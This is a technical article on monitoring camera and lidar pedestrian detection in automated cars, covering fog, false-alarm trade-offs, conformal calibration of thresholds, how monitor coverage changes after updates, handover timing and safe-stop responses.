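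Bansal and colleagues tested the check on recorded drives in clear weather, where it missed none of the 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk. They also simulated a car approaching a stationary vehicle and removed that vehicle from the main detector's output. At speeds up to the calculated safe speed of 64 km/h, the car avoided every collision that full braking from the start would have prevented.

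The proof assumes that every laser beam returns an echo from the first solid object it meets, which is not true in fog. The researchers' rule of thumb is that the lidar's range falls to a tenth in haze and a hundredth in dense fog. That is probably too pessimistic, because it ignores how much echoes weaken with distance even in clear air. The earlier estimate was a range of 17 metres for a dark surface when visibility is 50 metres. A car that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes hard could stop within that distance from at most about 44 km/h.

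Fog can also cause false alarms, which might make a car brake for fog. The check assumes that the lowest point in each column lies on the road, but echoes from droplets close to the car violate that assumption.

The check covers only obstacles that the main system missed. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving: A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) combines sensor data with plausibility checks to detect dangerous errors in the position and speed of objects that the main system has found.

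### When both sources miss the same pedestrian

Every comparison monitor relies on its two sources failing at different times. The probability that both miss a pedestrian is the product of their miss rates if they fail independently, but it can be much higher if the same conditions cause both to fail.

The miss rates in this example are invented. Each row describes 1,000 pedestrians in front of a car with a camera and a lidar:

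| Conditions | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Camera misses that comparison reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear night, independent misses | 300 | 20 | 6 | 294 (98%) |
| Dense fog, independent misses | 300 | 300 | 90 | 210 (70%) |
| Dense fog, correlated misses | 300 | 300 | 240 | 60 (20%) |

The last row is more realistic for fog, because both sensors have trouble detecting a pedestrian who is far away or behind an especially dense fog bank. Dark clothing can also affect both sensors.

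The same numbers show that agreement between the camera and lidar can be weak evidence that a road is empty. Suppose a pedestrian is present on one in 100 stretches of road, and ignore false detections. If the camera reports nobody in dense fog, the chance that someone is there is about 1 in 330. If the lidar also reports nobody, the chance falls only to about 1 in 410. On the clear night, the chance when both report nobody is about 1 in 16,500, because the lidar rarely misses the people the camera cannot detect.

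In Liao and colleagues' results for ordinary scenes, the detector and the depth map tended to miss the same objects. The depth map found 75% of the objects that the detector found but only 30% of those it missed. Both missed the same 36% of all objects, compared with 25% if their misses had been independent. A second program working on the same image misses the same objects wherever the image lacks the information needed to detect them.

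Radar is the most independent check on a camera in fog, but it also misses pedestrians, which limits how many it can add to the camera's detections. Another option is to use sensors in other places. In *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring*, Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues propose comparing a car's detections with those that roadside sensors and other vehicles send by radio. In fog, a roadside camera close to a pedestrian would capture her with far more contrast than a camera in a car further away. The proposal is still a concept without test results. It would work only where such equipment exists, and Castelino and colleagues warn that monitoring from outside the vehicle may be too slow.

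### The dispute over camera-only cars

Tesla and Waymo disagree about whether a driverless car needs a second kind of sensor. Tesla relies on cameras and removed its radar in 2021, according to Lambert's *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* (2026). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has called lidar a "fool's errand" (Carscoops, *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand*, 2026). In 2025, he argued that radar and lidar reduce safety because the software has to decide which sensor is right when their readings conflict with the cameras', and this ambiguity adds risk.

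Diagnosability theory supports part of this argument, since a disagreement between two sources doesn't show which one is wrong. Frequent false disagreements would also make a car brake unnecessarily. At ten comparisons a second, one error in every 10,000 comparisons would cause a false alarm about every 17 minutes.

Removing the radar ends the disagreement between sensors, but the camera still misses the same pedestrians and the car has one less way to detect them. The car can also slow down before the monitor determines which sensor is right.

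Waymo uses cameras, lidar and radar together, and its *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes the three sensors as complementary, especially in bad weather. The company's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argues in *Musk a qualifié le lidar de « quête vaine »* that camera-only systems reach their safety limits well before they are good enough to drive without a person.

Both companies are defending designs they have already chosen, and their statements include no rates of missed pedestrians or false alarms. Musk was more informative in October 2026, when he explained why Tesla's robotaxi service was limited at night and so conceded a weakness. Lambert reports that the service was limited because pets are hard to see, and argues that lidar and radar would solve the problem. The limit shows that darkness still restricts a camera-only service, but not how often the cars miss pedestrians,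 who are larger than pets.

A second sensor helps only if the software acts on what it detects. In ADAC's fog test, cars with more sensors did not always brake better. Of the two sensors Tesla leaves out, lidar would help more on a clear night and radar would help more in dense fog.

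## Trading missed pedestrians against false alarms

Every monitor reduces its evidence to a number, such as a visibility, a robustness value or an estimated probability of a miss, and raises an alarm when that number crosses a threshold. A more sensitive threshold catches more misses but raises more false alarms. Engineers must also set the detector's own confidence threshold, which involves a similar trade-off.

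### False alarms per hour

A monitor that checks 10 frames a second checks 36,000 frames an hour. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of good frames, it raises 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds. To raise only one false alarm every ten hours, it could wrongly flag no more than one good frame in 360,000.

Dangerous misses are much rarer than good frames. Suppose the detector dangerously misses a pedestrian once in 1,000 hours of driving, and the monitor catches half of these misses but averages 36 false alarms an hour. In 2,000 hours, the monitor would raise about one useful alarm and 72,000 false ones.

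A published false alarm rate means little without its unit. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) tested alarms meant to predict driver takeovers. At the same threshold, the false alarm rate was 5.3% when counted over short intervals and 10.0% when counted over longer windows. Neither figure gives the number of false alarms per hour of driving, which is what a driver or passenger would notice.

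### Waiting for several frames

A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for several suspicious frames before it raises an alarm, but it will then miss more real failures. Suppose a monitor checks 10 frames per second and its errors in different frames are independent. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of frames, requiring three flagged frames in a row would produce a false alarm only about once in 28,000 hours. But if it flags 80% of the frames in which the detector is missing someone, it would flag three such frames in a row only 51% of the time. Requiring three of the last five frames would raise this to 94%, with a false alarm about once in 2,800 hours.

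However, errors in successive frames are not independent. A shadow that causes an error in one frame usually stays in view for another second or two. If the 36 errors an hour come in two runs of 18 frames, the monitor can merge each run into one alarm, but waiting for a third frame before raising an alarm won't prevent either one.

Waiting also uses up distance. At 10 frames a second, waiting for the third suspicious frame instead of reacting to the first adds 0.2 seconds, or 2.8 metres at 50 km/h. Waiting for the tenth adds 0.9 seconds, or 12.5 metres. The car needs 21 metres to stop, so if it waits for the tenth frame, the first must come while the pedestrian is still at least 33 metres away.

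*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) tested a safety monitor on a simulated emergency braking system. A neural network estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and the monitor checked whether rain had made those images too different from the training images. For each image, it calculated a p-value, the share of ordinary reference images that look at least as unusual. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever p fell below 0.01 would flag about 1% of ordinary frames. At 20 frames a second, that is about one false alarm every five seconds.

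The researchers therefore combined the p-values of several frames by multiplying one factor for each:

M = Π ε·p^(ε−1)

With ε = 0.5, each frame contributes a factor of 0.5/√p. Five frames with p = 0.01 give M = 3,125. One frame with p = 0.01 and four with p = 0.5 give only 1.25, so a single unusual frame has little effect on M. Cai and Koutsoukos averaged M over all values of ε between 0 and 1 and raised an alarm when the result was high.

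They simulated 108 approaches with familiar amounts of rain and 92 in which the rain became heavier than in training. These are the results for the faster of their two monitors, using the stricter of two thresholds for each window:

| Frames combined | Approaches with a false alarm, out of 108 | Approaches without a needed alarm, out of 92 | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.04 s |
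| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 s |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 s |

The longest window gave the shortest delay, because weak evidence in each of 20 frames can add up to a clear signal. Part of the delay arose because the rain in the test thickened gradually. Even so, a car at 50 km/h travels 9 metres in 0.66 seconds.

The absence of false alarms in the 108 familiar approaches is weaker evidence of a low false-alarm rate than it looks. One approach that the researchers describe lasted 7 seconds. If the others were about as long, all 108 add up to only about 13 minutes of driving. A monitor that averaged 14 false alarms an hour would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in that time.

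### Setting the detector's threshold with conformal risk control

Engineers can also reduce misses directly by lowering the detector's confidence threshold. Conformal risk control is a statistical method that chooses this threshold so that the expected miss rate stays under a limit α. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) proved in *Conformal Risk Control* that this guarantee holds for any model and any distribution of data, provided that the calibration data and the new data are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order.

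Engineers first collect n labelled calibration images that the detector did not see in training. For each candidate threshold, they calculate the share of pedestrians missed in each image and average these shares to get R. They then choose the highest threshold that satisfies

n/(n+1)·R + 1/(n+1) ≤ α

The second term accounts for the next image by assuming the worst case, in which the detector misses everyone in it and the miss rate is 1. The left side is therefore the highest possible average miss rate over all n + 1 images. If the new image is equally likely to be any one of the n + 1, its expected miss rate cannot exceed that average. The proof also requires that lowering the threshold never increases the number of misses.

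Solving for R gives R ≤ α − (1 − α)/n. With few images, the detector has to do much better than the limit:

| Calibration images | Highest R allowed for a 20% limit | Highest R allowed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | Unattainable |
| 20 | 16% | Unattainable |
| 200 | 19.6% | 0.5% |
| 2,000 | 19.96% | 0.95% |

For example, YOLOv12-S missed 19.8% of pedestrians at a threshold of 0.25. If that were its R on 200 calibration images, it would narrowly fail the 20% limit, and engineers would have to lower its threshold a little further.

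The limit applies to the average over many possible sets of calibration images, so a carmaker that calibrates its detector once can still end up with a miss rate above the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues demonstrated this on medical images, where they limited the share of each growth that a model left unmarked to 10%. In 1,000 random splits, each with 1,000 calibration images, the miss rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits exceeded the limit.

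A stricter method, Learn then Test, caps the probability of choosing a threshold whose error rate exceeds a set limit. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, apply it to a lidar detector for automated vehicles. With an error limit of 1% and a 5% cap on the probability of choosing a threshold that exceeds it, the method needs at least 299 independent recordings without an error.

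### A separate threshold for each kind of weather

A confidence threshold calibrated on mixed weather can meet the limit overall but break it in fog. In November 2026, Taylor and colleagues tested whether calibrating a separate threshold for each kind of weather solves this. They used the camera detector YOLOv8x, without retraining it, and the first step of a method from *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025). That method calibrates the confidence threshold first, then the boxes and categories.

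They used two collections of real road images. DAWN has 889 usable images of fog, rain, snow and sand, 256 of them in fog. From BDD100K they used 8,090 images, grouped by weather and time of day. The limit was 20%:

| Test images | Calibration | Objects missed | False detections per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, each of four kinds of weather | Separate | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
| DAWN, fog | One threshold for all weather | 25.1% | Not reported |
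| BDD100K, night | Clear days | 28–36% | Not reported |
| BDD100K, night | Separate | Within the limit | 43–117 |

In fog, the single threshold broke the limit in 98% of 200 random splits of the images, so the failure was not due to one unlucky split. Separate thresholds met the limit in every DAWN weather group.

At night, keeping missed pedestrians within the limit led to 117 false detections per image. A car that processed 10 images a second would receive more than 1,000 false detections a second. A tracker might remove those that last only one frame, but false detections caused by a post or a parked trailer would persist. The planner could not brake for all of them, so the detector's output would be unusable even though it met the limit.

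Between 11% and 18% of objects had no matching box even at a score threshold of 0.001, the lowest the researchers kept. This detector therefore could not meet a 10% limit on missed objects in those conditions.

The miss rate covers vehicles, two-wheelers and people together, and Taylor and colleagues do not report it for people alone. If one object in ten were a pedestrian, a detector could miss 50% of the pedestrians and 16.7% of everything else and still meet the 20% limit. A carmaker would need a separate limit for pedestrians, preferably for those within stopping distance.

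### Choosing the price of a miss

In this method, engineers choose the miss rate and have to accept however many false detections result. Taylor and colleagues propose that engineers instead choose λ, the number of false detections they would accept to avoid one miss.

The rule follows from comparing two expected costs. If a box has a probability p of marking a real object, keeping it costs on average 1 − p false detections, and dropping it costs λ·p. Keeping the box is therefore the cheaper choice when

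p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a miss counts as much as a false detection, and the software keeps boxes with a probability of at least 50%. The cut-off falls to 9.1% with λ = 10 and to about 1% with λ = 100.

Researchers often tune detectors to the highest F1 score. For this detector, that means treating a missed object as only about 1.8 times as bad as a false detection (λ ≈ 1.8), which is hard to defend when the object is a pedestrian in front of the car.

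Taylor and colleagues estimated p with a second model, which they trained on 21,831 images from BDD100K. It uses 68 features of each box, including its size, its position and signals from inside the detector. The model does not need weather data, which is useful because their attempts to recognise fog from the camera image failed.

The estimates were too low in real fog. Of the boxes in DAWN's fog images with estimates near the 9.1% cut-off, 17% marked real objects. With λ = 10, the expected loss is 1.7 for dropping such a box and 0.83 for keeping it, so the rule wrongly drops boxes just below the cut-off. Taylor and colleagues plan to recalibrate the model for each condition and add a limit on misses, but had done neither when they published the proposal.

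The proposal also does not specify a value for λ. A false detection on the pavement may have no effect, while one directly ahead can make the vehicle brake hard with another car close behind. A single λ gives both false detections the same weight, and gives a missed pedestrian at 100 metres the same weight as one at 15 metres.

### When the calibration images differ from the drive

Conformal risk control assumes that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that all orderings of them are equally likely. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) points out that practical data may violate this assumption. Fog violates it because it persists. A vehicle that enters a fog bank records a thousand foggy images in a row rather than a random mixture of weather.

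Suppose 90% of the calibration images are clear, with a miss rate of 15%, and 10% are foggy, with a miss rate of 60%. The average miss rate is 19.5%, which meets a limit of 20% given enough images, but during an hour in fog the detector misses 60% of pedestrians.

Separate thresholds fix this only if the car identifies the weather correctly. If the miss rate in fog is 20% with the fog threshold and 40% with the clear-weather threshold, and the car labels a tenth of foggy images as clear, the overall miss rate in fog rises to 22%. To bring it back to 20%, the miss rate with the fog threshold would have to fall to 17.8%, which may be impossible if 11% to 18% of objects have no box at all. Patel and Jung likewise argue that errors in the rain signal must count towards the limit.

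Even a correct "fog" label is too broad if visibility is 200 metres in most of the calibration images but 40 metres where the car is driving.

Angelopoulos and colleagues derived a bound on how much a mismatch can add to the expected miss rate. To compute it, they take the total variation distance between each calibration image's distribution and the new image's, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and sum these distances. With 200 calibration images and a distance of only 0.005 for each, the sum is 1, so the bound on the miss rate exceeds 100%, though the actual rate may be far lower. The 2023 extension gives more weight to calibration images that resemble the current one. Taylor and colleagues object that nobody knows the remaining mismatch in practice, so engineers can only guess at the weights.

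Another option is to calibrate a threshold for each kind of weather and always use the lowest. The car then does not have to identify the weather, and the limit on missed pedestrians holds in every kind of weather the engineers tested. But on a clear day, the car would still use the threshold set for the worst conditions and raise many false alarms.

Patel and Jung show that a threshold set in clear weather can fail in new weather without an obvious warning. They chose theirs to keep the share of wrong car detections below 10%. In one test, that share was 9% in clear weather but 17% in rain, even though the AUROC of the uncertainty scores rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856. A monitor with a good AUROC in fog may therefore still need a new threshold there.

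The result comes from only 24 rainy scenes, and frames from the same scene resemble each other. When the researchers counted scenes instead of frames, they had too little data to show whether the threshold held in rain. The same caution applies to fog, because 2,000 frames from one foggy drive provide far fewer than 2,000 independent tests.

### An average does not protect each pedestrian

Even if every assumption holds, a 20% limit on the miss rate applies only to the average across images. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) warns that an average guarantee can leave whole groups with inaccurate predictions. For example, a detector might miss 12% of people in light clothes and 92% of people in dark clothes. If one pedestrian in ten wears dark clothes, the overall miss rate is 20%.

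The same paper explains that, without assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee 20% for each individual only by giving answers too broad to be useful. For a pedestrian detector, this would be like reporting a person everywhere.

Engineers can protect groups that they define in advance, such as people in dark clothes, children and people partly hidden by cars, by calibrating a separate threshold for each group and using the lowest. Because that threshold applies to everyone, the system doesn't have to identify which group a pedestrian belongs to. However, each group needs enough labelled images, and adding a group either leaves the threshold unchanged or lowers it, which adds false detections.

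Averaging miss rates over images also gives a lone pedestrian more weight than one in a crowd. If the detector misses the only pedestrian in one image and one of ten in another, the average miss rate per image is 55%, although it missed only 2 of 11 people (18%). This weighting may suit an empty road at night, but it understates misses in a crowd.

Neither average precision nor a miss rate per image shows whether a detector keeps missing the same people as the vehicle approaches them. A detector with a 20% miss rate would miss a pedestrian in ten images in a row on about one approach in ten million if its misses were independent, but on one approach in five if it always missed the same people.

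### Judging a monitor by its effect on the car

Counting correct and false alarms treats every error alike, whether the missed pedestrian is on the pavement or in front of the bumper. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures based on what happens to the vehicle. Engineers first define a safety score, which might fall when the car hits someone, and a mission score, which might rise while the car is moving. They then compare average scores:

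| Measure | Calculation | Desired value |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | Safety with the monitor minus safety without it | High |
| Residual hazard | Safety with a perfect detector minus safety with the monitor | Low |
| Availability cost | Mission score without the monitor minus mission score with it | Low |

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard that the detector would cause without a monitor. All three measures are necessary because a monitor that stopped the car at the start of every trip would have no residual hazard but the highest possible availability cost.

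Guerin and colleagues applied them to a simulated car with a pedestrian detector and automatic braking. A pedestrian stepped out between parked cars. The car braked if the detector placed a box in a zone ahead of the car. The monitor stopped the car when image contrast fell too low, a check meant for conditions such as fog, or when boxes changed implausibly between frames.

The researchers ran the scene 53 times with 12 kinds of image disturbance, including smoke, rain, sun flare, noise and altered brightness. Smoke was the closest to fog, which was not among the 12. They evaluated the same monitor in two ways:

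| What the researchers counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor's frame-level results look better than its effect on driving. The detector made an error in 24.7% of frames, and the monitor caught about three quarters of these errors while raising false alarms in only 6.5% of frames. Without the monitor, collisions occurred in 15% of runs. The monitor prevented half of these collisions but reduced the car's driving time by 80%.

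The difference arises because one alarm ended the drive, and a false alarm rate of 6.5% means about 14 false alarms in each 220-frame run. A gentler response to alarms would have lost less driving time. The simulated car also stopped instantly, so a real car, which needs distance to stop, would probably have avoided fewer collisions. The estimate that the monitor prevents half of collisions is rough because it is based on about eight collisions in total, and the results do not show how the monitor would perform in fog alone.

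Another approach combines both kinds of harm in one number. In *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, Yuhas and Easwaran (2023) define risk as the probability of each dangerous event multiplied by its severity, added over all events. Either the detector or the monitor can trigger the brakes in their system, so adding the monitor makes the car less likely to fail to brake for a hazard and more likely to brake unnecessarily.

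Tuning the detector and monitor together reduced this risk by up to 42.3% without using more computing time. The result depends on the severity assumed for each event. The model also assumes that successive frames are independent, which the paper acknowledges is not strictly true.

The calculation can show that a monitor does more harm than good. *RESCUE* (2026) gives an example from robots that handle objects, where an alarm stops and resets the robot. One monitor caught 87.9% of failures, but it would have been worth using only if its false alarm rate was below 1.01%. Its target rate was 5% and its rate in the test was 7.25%, so acting on its alarms was worse than never intervening. For a car, the break-even rate depends on how often the detector fails dangerously, how many of those failures the monitor catches in time, and how much harm a needless response does.

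### Why a software update can weaken a monitor

A monitor's coverage is the share of dangerous failures that it detects and prevents from causing an accident. Engineers can reuse an old coverage measurement after a software update only if the update doesn't change coverage. In that case, they only have to retest the driving software, and can estimate the new accident rate by multiplying the new failure rate by 1 minus the old coverage.

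Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, argue that this calculation is unsound because coverage depends on which failures occur. An update may remove mainly the failures that the monitor used to catch. The remaining failures are then harder for the monitor to catch, so its coverage falls even though the monitor itself is unchanged.

Suppose a detector misses 100 pedestrians in a test on foggy nights. It detects 60 of them at first but then loses them, and it never detects the other 40. A persistence monitor catches 54 of the first group and none of the second, so its coverage is 54% and 46 misses remain. Retraining then reduces the first group to 10 but leaves the second unchanged. The monitor now catches 9 of the 50 misses, so its coverage falls to 18% and 41 remain. Engineers who assumed coverage was still 54% would expect only 23 to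 remain.

Terrosi and colleagues tested the argument with a simulated driverless car. A neural network drove it, and a separate monitor used lidar and conventional software to brake before a collision. They saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version on 2,400 trips, with and without the monitor. These are the results for two versions in traffic with twice the usual number of vehicles:

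| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per kilometre without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Coverage | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per kilometre with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The fifth version had 26% fewer crashes than the second when driving without the monitor, but 18% more with it. The 18% increase was at the worst of four traffic levels. Averaged over all four, the crash rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. A prediction based on the old coverage would have been 0.107, which is 39% too low.

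The monitor made every version of the car safer, so the experiment is not a reason to go without one. The driver tested was also very poor by real standards, and the researchers present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not that it is common. In the experiment, the monitor could not cause accidents, for instance by braking hard in front of another car.

The lidar monitor shared neither its sensor nor its method with the driving network, but its coverage still fell, so building a monitor separately is not enough to keep its coverage constant. Guerin and colleagues likewise limit their measures to a particular detector and set of driving conditions.

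Carmakers would have to test the detector and monitor together after every update. Replaying recorded drives can show which of the detector's misses the monitor fails to catch, but not how the car would have moved after an alarm. Under Patel and Jung's formula for the minimum amount of data, engineers need 299 independent dangerous failures, all of which the monitor catches, to show with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 99%. Collecting these failures takes longer as the detector improves.

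## What the car does when detection is judged unreliable

An alarm protects a pedestrian only if the car changes its behaviour in time. The available responses range from a change inside the detection software to taking the car off the road. This table lists them from mildest to most severe, with automated driving meaning Levels 3 to 5:

| Response | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
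| Lower the detection threshold | Possible, but causes more false braking | Possible, if the car slows gently for weak detections |
| Switch to a detector or sensor suited to the conditions | Yes | Yes |
| Slow down | Only if the function controls the speed, as cruise control does | Yes |
| Warn the driver | Yes, and often the only response | Only at Level 3 |
| Hand over control | The driver is already responsible and must take over at once | Only at Level 3 |
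| Carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre | Useful if the driver does not respond | Yes |
| Refuse to start, or leave the area | The function refuses to switch on | Yes, for one car or a whole fleet |

Lowering the detection threshold recovers only pedestrians who have a low-scoring box, and it adds false detections. A driverless car can ease off the accelerator when a low-scoring box appears and brake hard only if the score rises. Automatic emergency braking is less able to respond gradually, because it acts late and brakes hard. The US standard, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR), also limits false braking. In its tests, a car drives over a steel plate and between two parked vehicles at 80 km/h, and the system must not add 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to the driver's own braking.

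The car could switch to an image-adjusting detector such as IA-YOLO in fog, or give more weight to radar. The replacement needs its own tests in those conditions. It also starts without any tracks, so the car should run both detectors for a few frames before relying on the new one.

If emergency braking switches itself off in fog, the car loses a backup that might still work for some pedestrians. Unless fog causes false braking, it is usually better to leave it on and tell the driver that it may not work.

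### Matching speed to detection distance

Slowing down is the most useful response for a car that controls its own speed, because it works even if nobody knows why detection has become unreliable. Solving the stopping distance formula for speed gives the highest speed at which the car can stop within a distance d:

v = a·(√(t² + 2d/a) − t)

If the detector reliably finds pedestrians only within 20 metres, with a delay t of 0.5 seconds and braking a of 7 m/s², the speed limit is 13.6 m/s, or about 49 km/h. The table also covers a wet road, assuming braking of 5 m/s², and a slippery road, with braking of 2.4 m/s². The slippery-road figure is roughly the braking implied by the wet-road stopping distance in the NIST stop-sign study.

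| Reliable detection distance | Dry road | Wet road | Slippery road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 32 km/h | 28 km/h | 21 km/h |
| 20 m | 49 km/h | 43 km/h | 31 km/h |
| 40 m | 73 km/h | 64 km/h | 46 km/h |

Halving the detection distance lowers the limit by only about a third, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. If the tracker takes another 0.2 seconds to confirm a pedestrian, the limit for a 20-metre detection distance on a dry road falls from 49 to 45 km/h.

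The distance in the formula is the distance at which this detector finds nearly all pedestrians, including those in dark clothes, rather than the visibility. Engineers have to measure it for each combination of fog and light. If a detector finds half of pedestrians at 40 metres and nearly all at 20, the car can travel at 49 km/h, rather than the 73 km/h that 40 metres would allow. That speed protects only someone who is already in the car's path when the car is 20 metres away. The car would have to be going slower still to stop for a person who steps off the kerb 8 metres ahead.

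The car also has to slow down before the pedestrian comes within range. Braking gently at 2 m/s² from 80 to 49 km/h takes 4.3 seconds and 77 metres. A car that starts braking this gently at the edge of a fog bank is therefore too fast for the first 77 metres inside it. Reports from cars further ahead could let it start braking before it reaches the fog. Waymo describes each of its vehicles as a mobile weather station that shares data with the rest of the fleet in the city.

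### The time budget of a handover

A Level 3 car can ask the driver to take over, but this takes time, and the car keeps moving meanwhile. The monitor must confirm that detection has degraded, the car must alert the driver, and the driver must respond.

Drivers vary widely in how quickly they take over. In a 2019 review of 129 takeover studies, Zhang and colleagues found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Many of those studies used urgent situations in driving simulators. In a 2017 simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers who were asked to take over without urgency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

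The next table uses the 2.7-second average and assumes 0.8 seconds for the monitor and 0.2 for the alert:

| Step | Time | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor confirms the degradation | 0.8 s | 11.1 m | 22.2 m |
| Car alerts the driver | 0.2 s | 2.8 m | 5.6 m |
| Driver takes control | 2.7 s | 37.5 m | 75.0 m |
| Total | 3.7 s | 51.4 m | 102.8 m |

Braking to a standstill adds about 14 metres at 50 km/h and 55 metres at 100 km/h. An average driver could therefore stop before reaching a pedestrian only if the monitor detected a problem while she was still at least 65 metres away at 50 km/h, or 158 metres away at 100 km/h. With the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, the car would cover 371 metres at 50 km/h before anyone took control. After taking control, a driver who has been reading still has to work out what is on the road.

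Handing control to a person therefore does not help the car avoid a pedestrian who is already 20 metres away in fog. It can work as a response to worsening conditions if the car keeps to a speed suited to its own detection until the person takes over.

UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function, normally requires the car to give the driver at least 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request before it begins to stop by itself. The car travels 139 metres in that time at 50 km/h and 278 metres at 100 km/h. The copy of the regulation published by MarkLines, an automotive information service, also requires the car to suspend anything else the driver is viewing on its built-in displays as soon as it makes the request.

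Switching off a film makes the driver look up, but fog impairs the driver's eyes as well as the cameras, because it reduces contrast before the light reaches the windscreen. When visibility is 50 metres, a pedestrian 40 metres away keeps only 9% of her contrast. At night, eyes that have been looking at a bright screen also need minutes to adapt fully to the dark. Even an alert driver may notice a pedestrian too late to stop. According to the German police figures mentioned earlier, drivers notice a person in dark clothing at night at about 25 metres, but a driver who takes one second to react needs 28 metres to stop from 50 km/h.

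In fog or low light, a handover gives the driver responsibility for a pedestrian whom neither the driver nor the car can detect. A handover makes more sense when the problem affects only the car, such as dirt on a camera or a type of scene missing from the detector's training data. The monitor would have to distinguish these problems from poor visibility. If it cannot, it is safer for the car to slow down first and then ask the driver to take over.

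Driver assistance formally has no such time budget, because the driver is supposed to be watching the road at all times. But a warning still has to come early enough for the driver to act on it, which is a central issue in the US investigation of Tesla's driver alerts.

### Braking and stopping in fog

If nobody takes over, the car has to reach a safer state by itself. A minimal risk manoeuvre usually involves gentler braking than an emergency stop, so that drivers behind can react. At 4 m/s², a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 24 metres to stop, and one at 100 km/h needs 96 metres. The detector is still unreliable over that distance, so the car must keep scanning for pedestrians and brake harder if one appears.

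A car that has stopped in a traffic lane is itself an obstacle in the fog. Suppose a driver behind it is travelling at 100 km/h, first sees it at 50 metres and takes 1.5 seconds to react. Only 8 metres then remain for braking, and the driver hits the stationary car at about 92 km/h. Hazard lights would help, because a bright lamp is visible from further away than an unlit object.

Slowing down without stopping reduces this danger a great deal:

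| Speed of the car ahead | Distance the following driver needs to match it | Result if the driver sees it at 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 35 m | No collision |
| 32 km/h | 54 m | Collision at a speed difference of about 26 km/h |
| 0 km/h | 97 m | Collision at about 92 km/h |

A speed low enough to protect a pedestrian can endanger the traffic behind. On a motorway, where pedestrians are rare and following traffic is fast, it is often better to slow moderately and leave at the next exit or stop on the hard shoulder. On a city street at 30 km/h, pedestrians are more common and following traffic is slower, so it is better to slow enough to protect pedestrians. Stopping in a live lane may also expose the car's own passengers to traffic if they get out.

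Stopping in a live traffic lane can be fatal. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Tesla Model 3 cars that came to a complete stop in live freeway lanes at night in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles struck both from behind, and both Tesla drivers died. Neither crash has a known connection with fog. Tesla's reports to the US regulator list a driver assistance system as verified to be engaged in both cases, but Tesla redacted the crash narratives, so the public cannot tell whether the software stopped the cars, or why.

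### Preventing repeated switching

A single threshold causes another problem when visibility is close to it. If the threshold is 100 metres, readings of 104, 97, 103, 98 and 106 metres would switch the alarm on and off twice. The car would brake and speed up repeatedly, annoying passengers and confusing the drivers behind. If each alarm triggered a handover, control would pass back and forth between the car and a person.

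Hysteresis solves this by using one threshold to start the response and a more demanding one to end it. If the alarm starts below 100 metres and ends only above 150, the same five readings trigger the alarm once, at 97 metres, and it stays on.

The gap between the visibility thresholds for starting and ending the response should be wide enough to absorb measurement error. Suppose the estimate of fog density can be up to 20% too high or too low. In steady fog with a true visibility of 120 metres, the visibility reading can then be anywhere from 100 to 150 metres. The highest possible reading is always 1.5 times the lowest, so a car that ends its response at 1.5 times the starting threshold will not switch repeatedly in steady fog.

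Hysteresis sometimes keeps the car slow for longer than necessary. Engineers can avoid much of the switching between speeds by reducing the limit gradually as detection distance shrinks, as in the speed table above. Hysteresis matters most for handovers and stops, which have no intermediate setting. A driver who has taken over in fog should probably keep control until the road has been clear for some time.

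### What the rules require

Rules for driver assistance largely leave the driver to deal with the system's limits. UN Regulation No. 171, which is in force, covers assistance that steers and controls speed together. According to its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, such systems "only assist the driver but never replace the driver". The regulation allows for the possibility that a system will fail to recognise some of the environmental conditions that limit it, and the driver stays responsible throughout.

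Regulation No. 157 requires more of the car because the driver may look away. It requires strategies to detect and compensate for conditions that shorten the sensors' range. Its examples are preventing the system from switching on, handing control back to the driver, and slowing down when visibility is too low. The regulation has been in force since 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties (United Nations, 2020).

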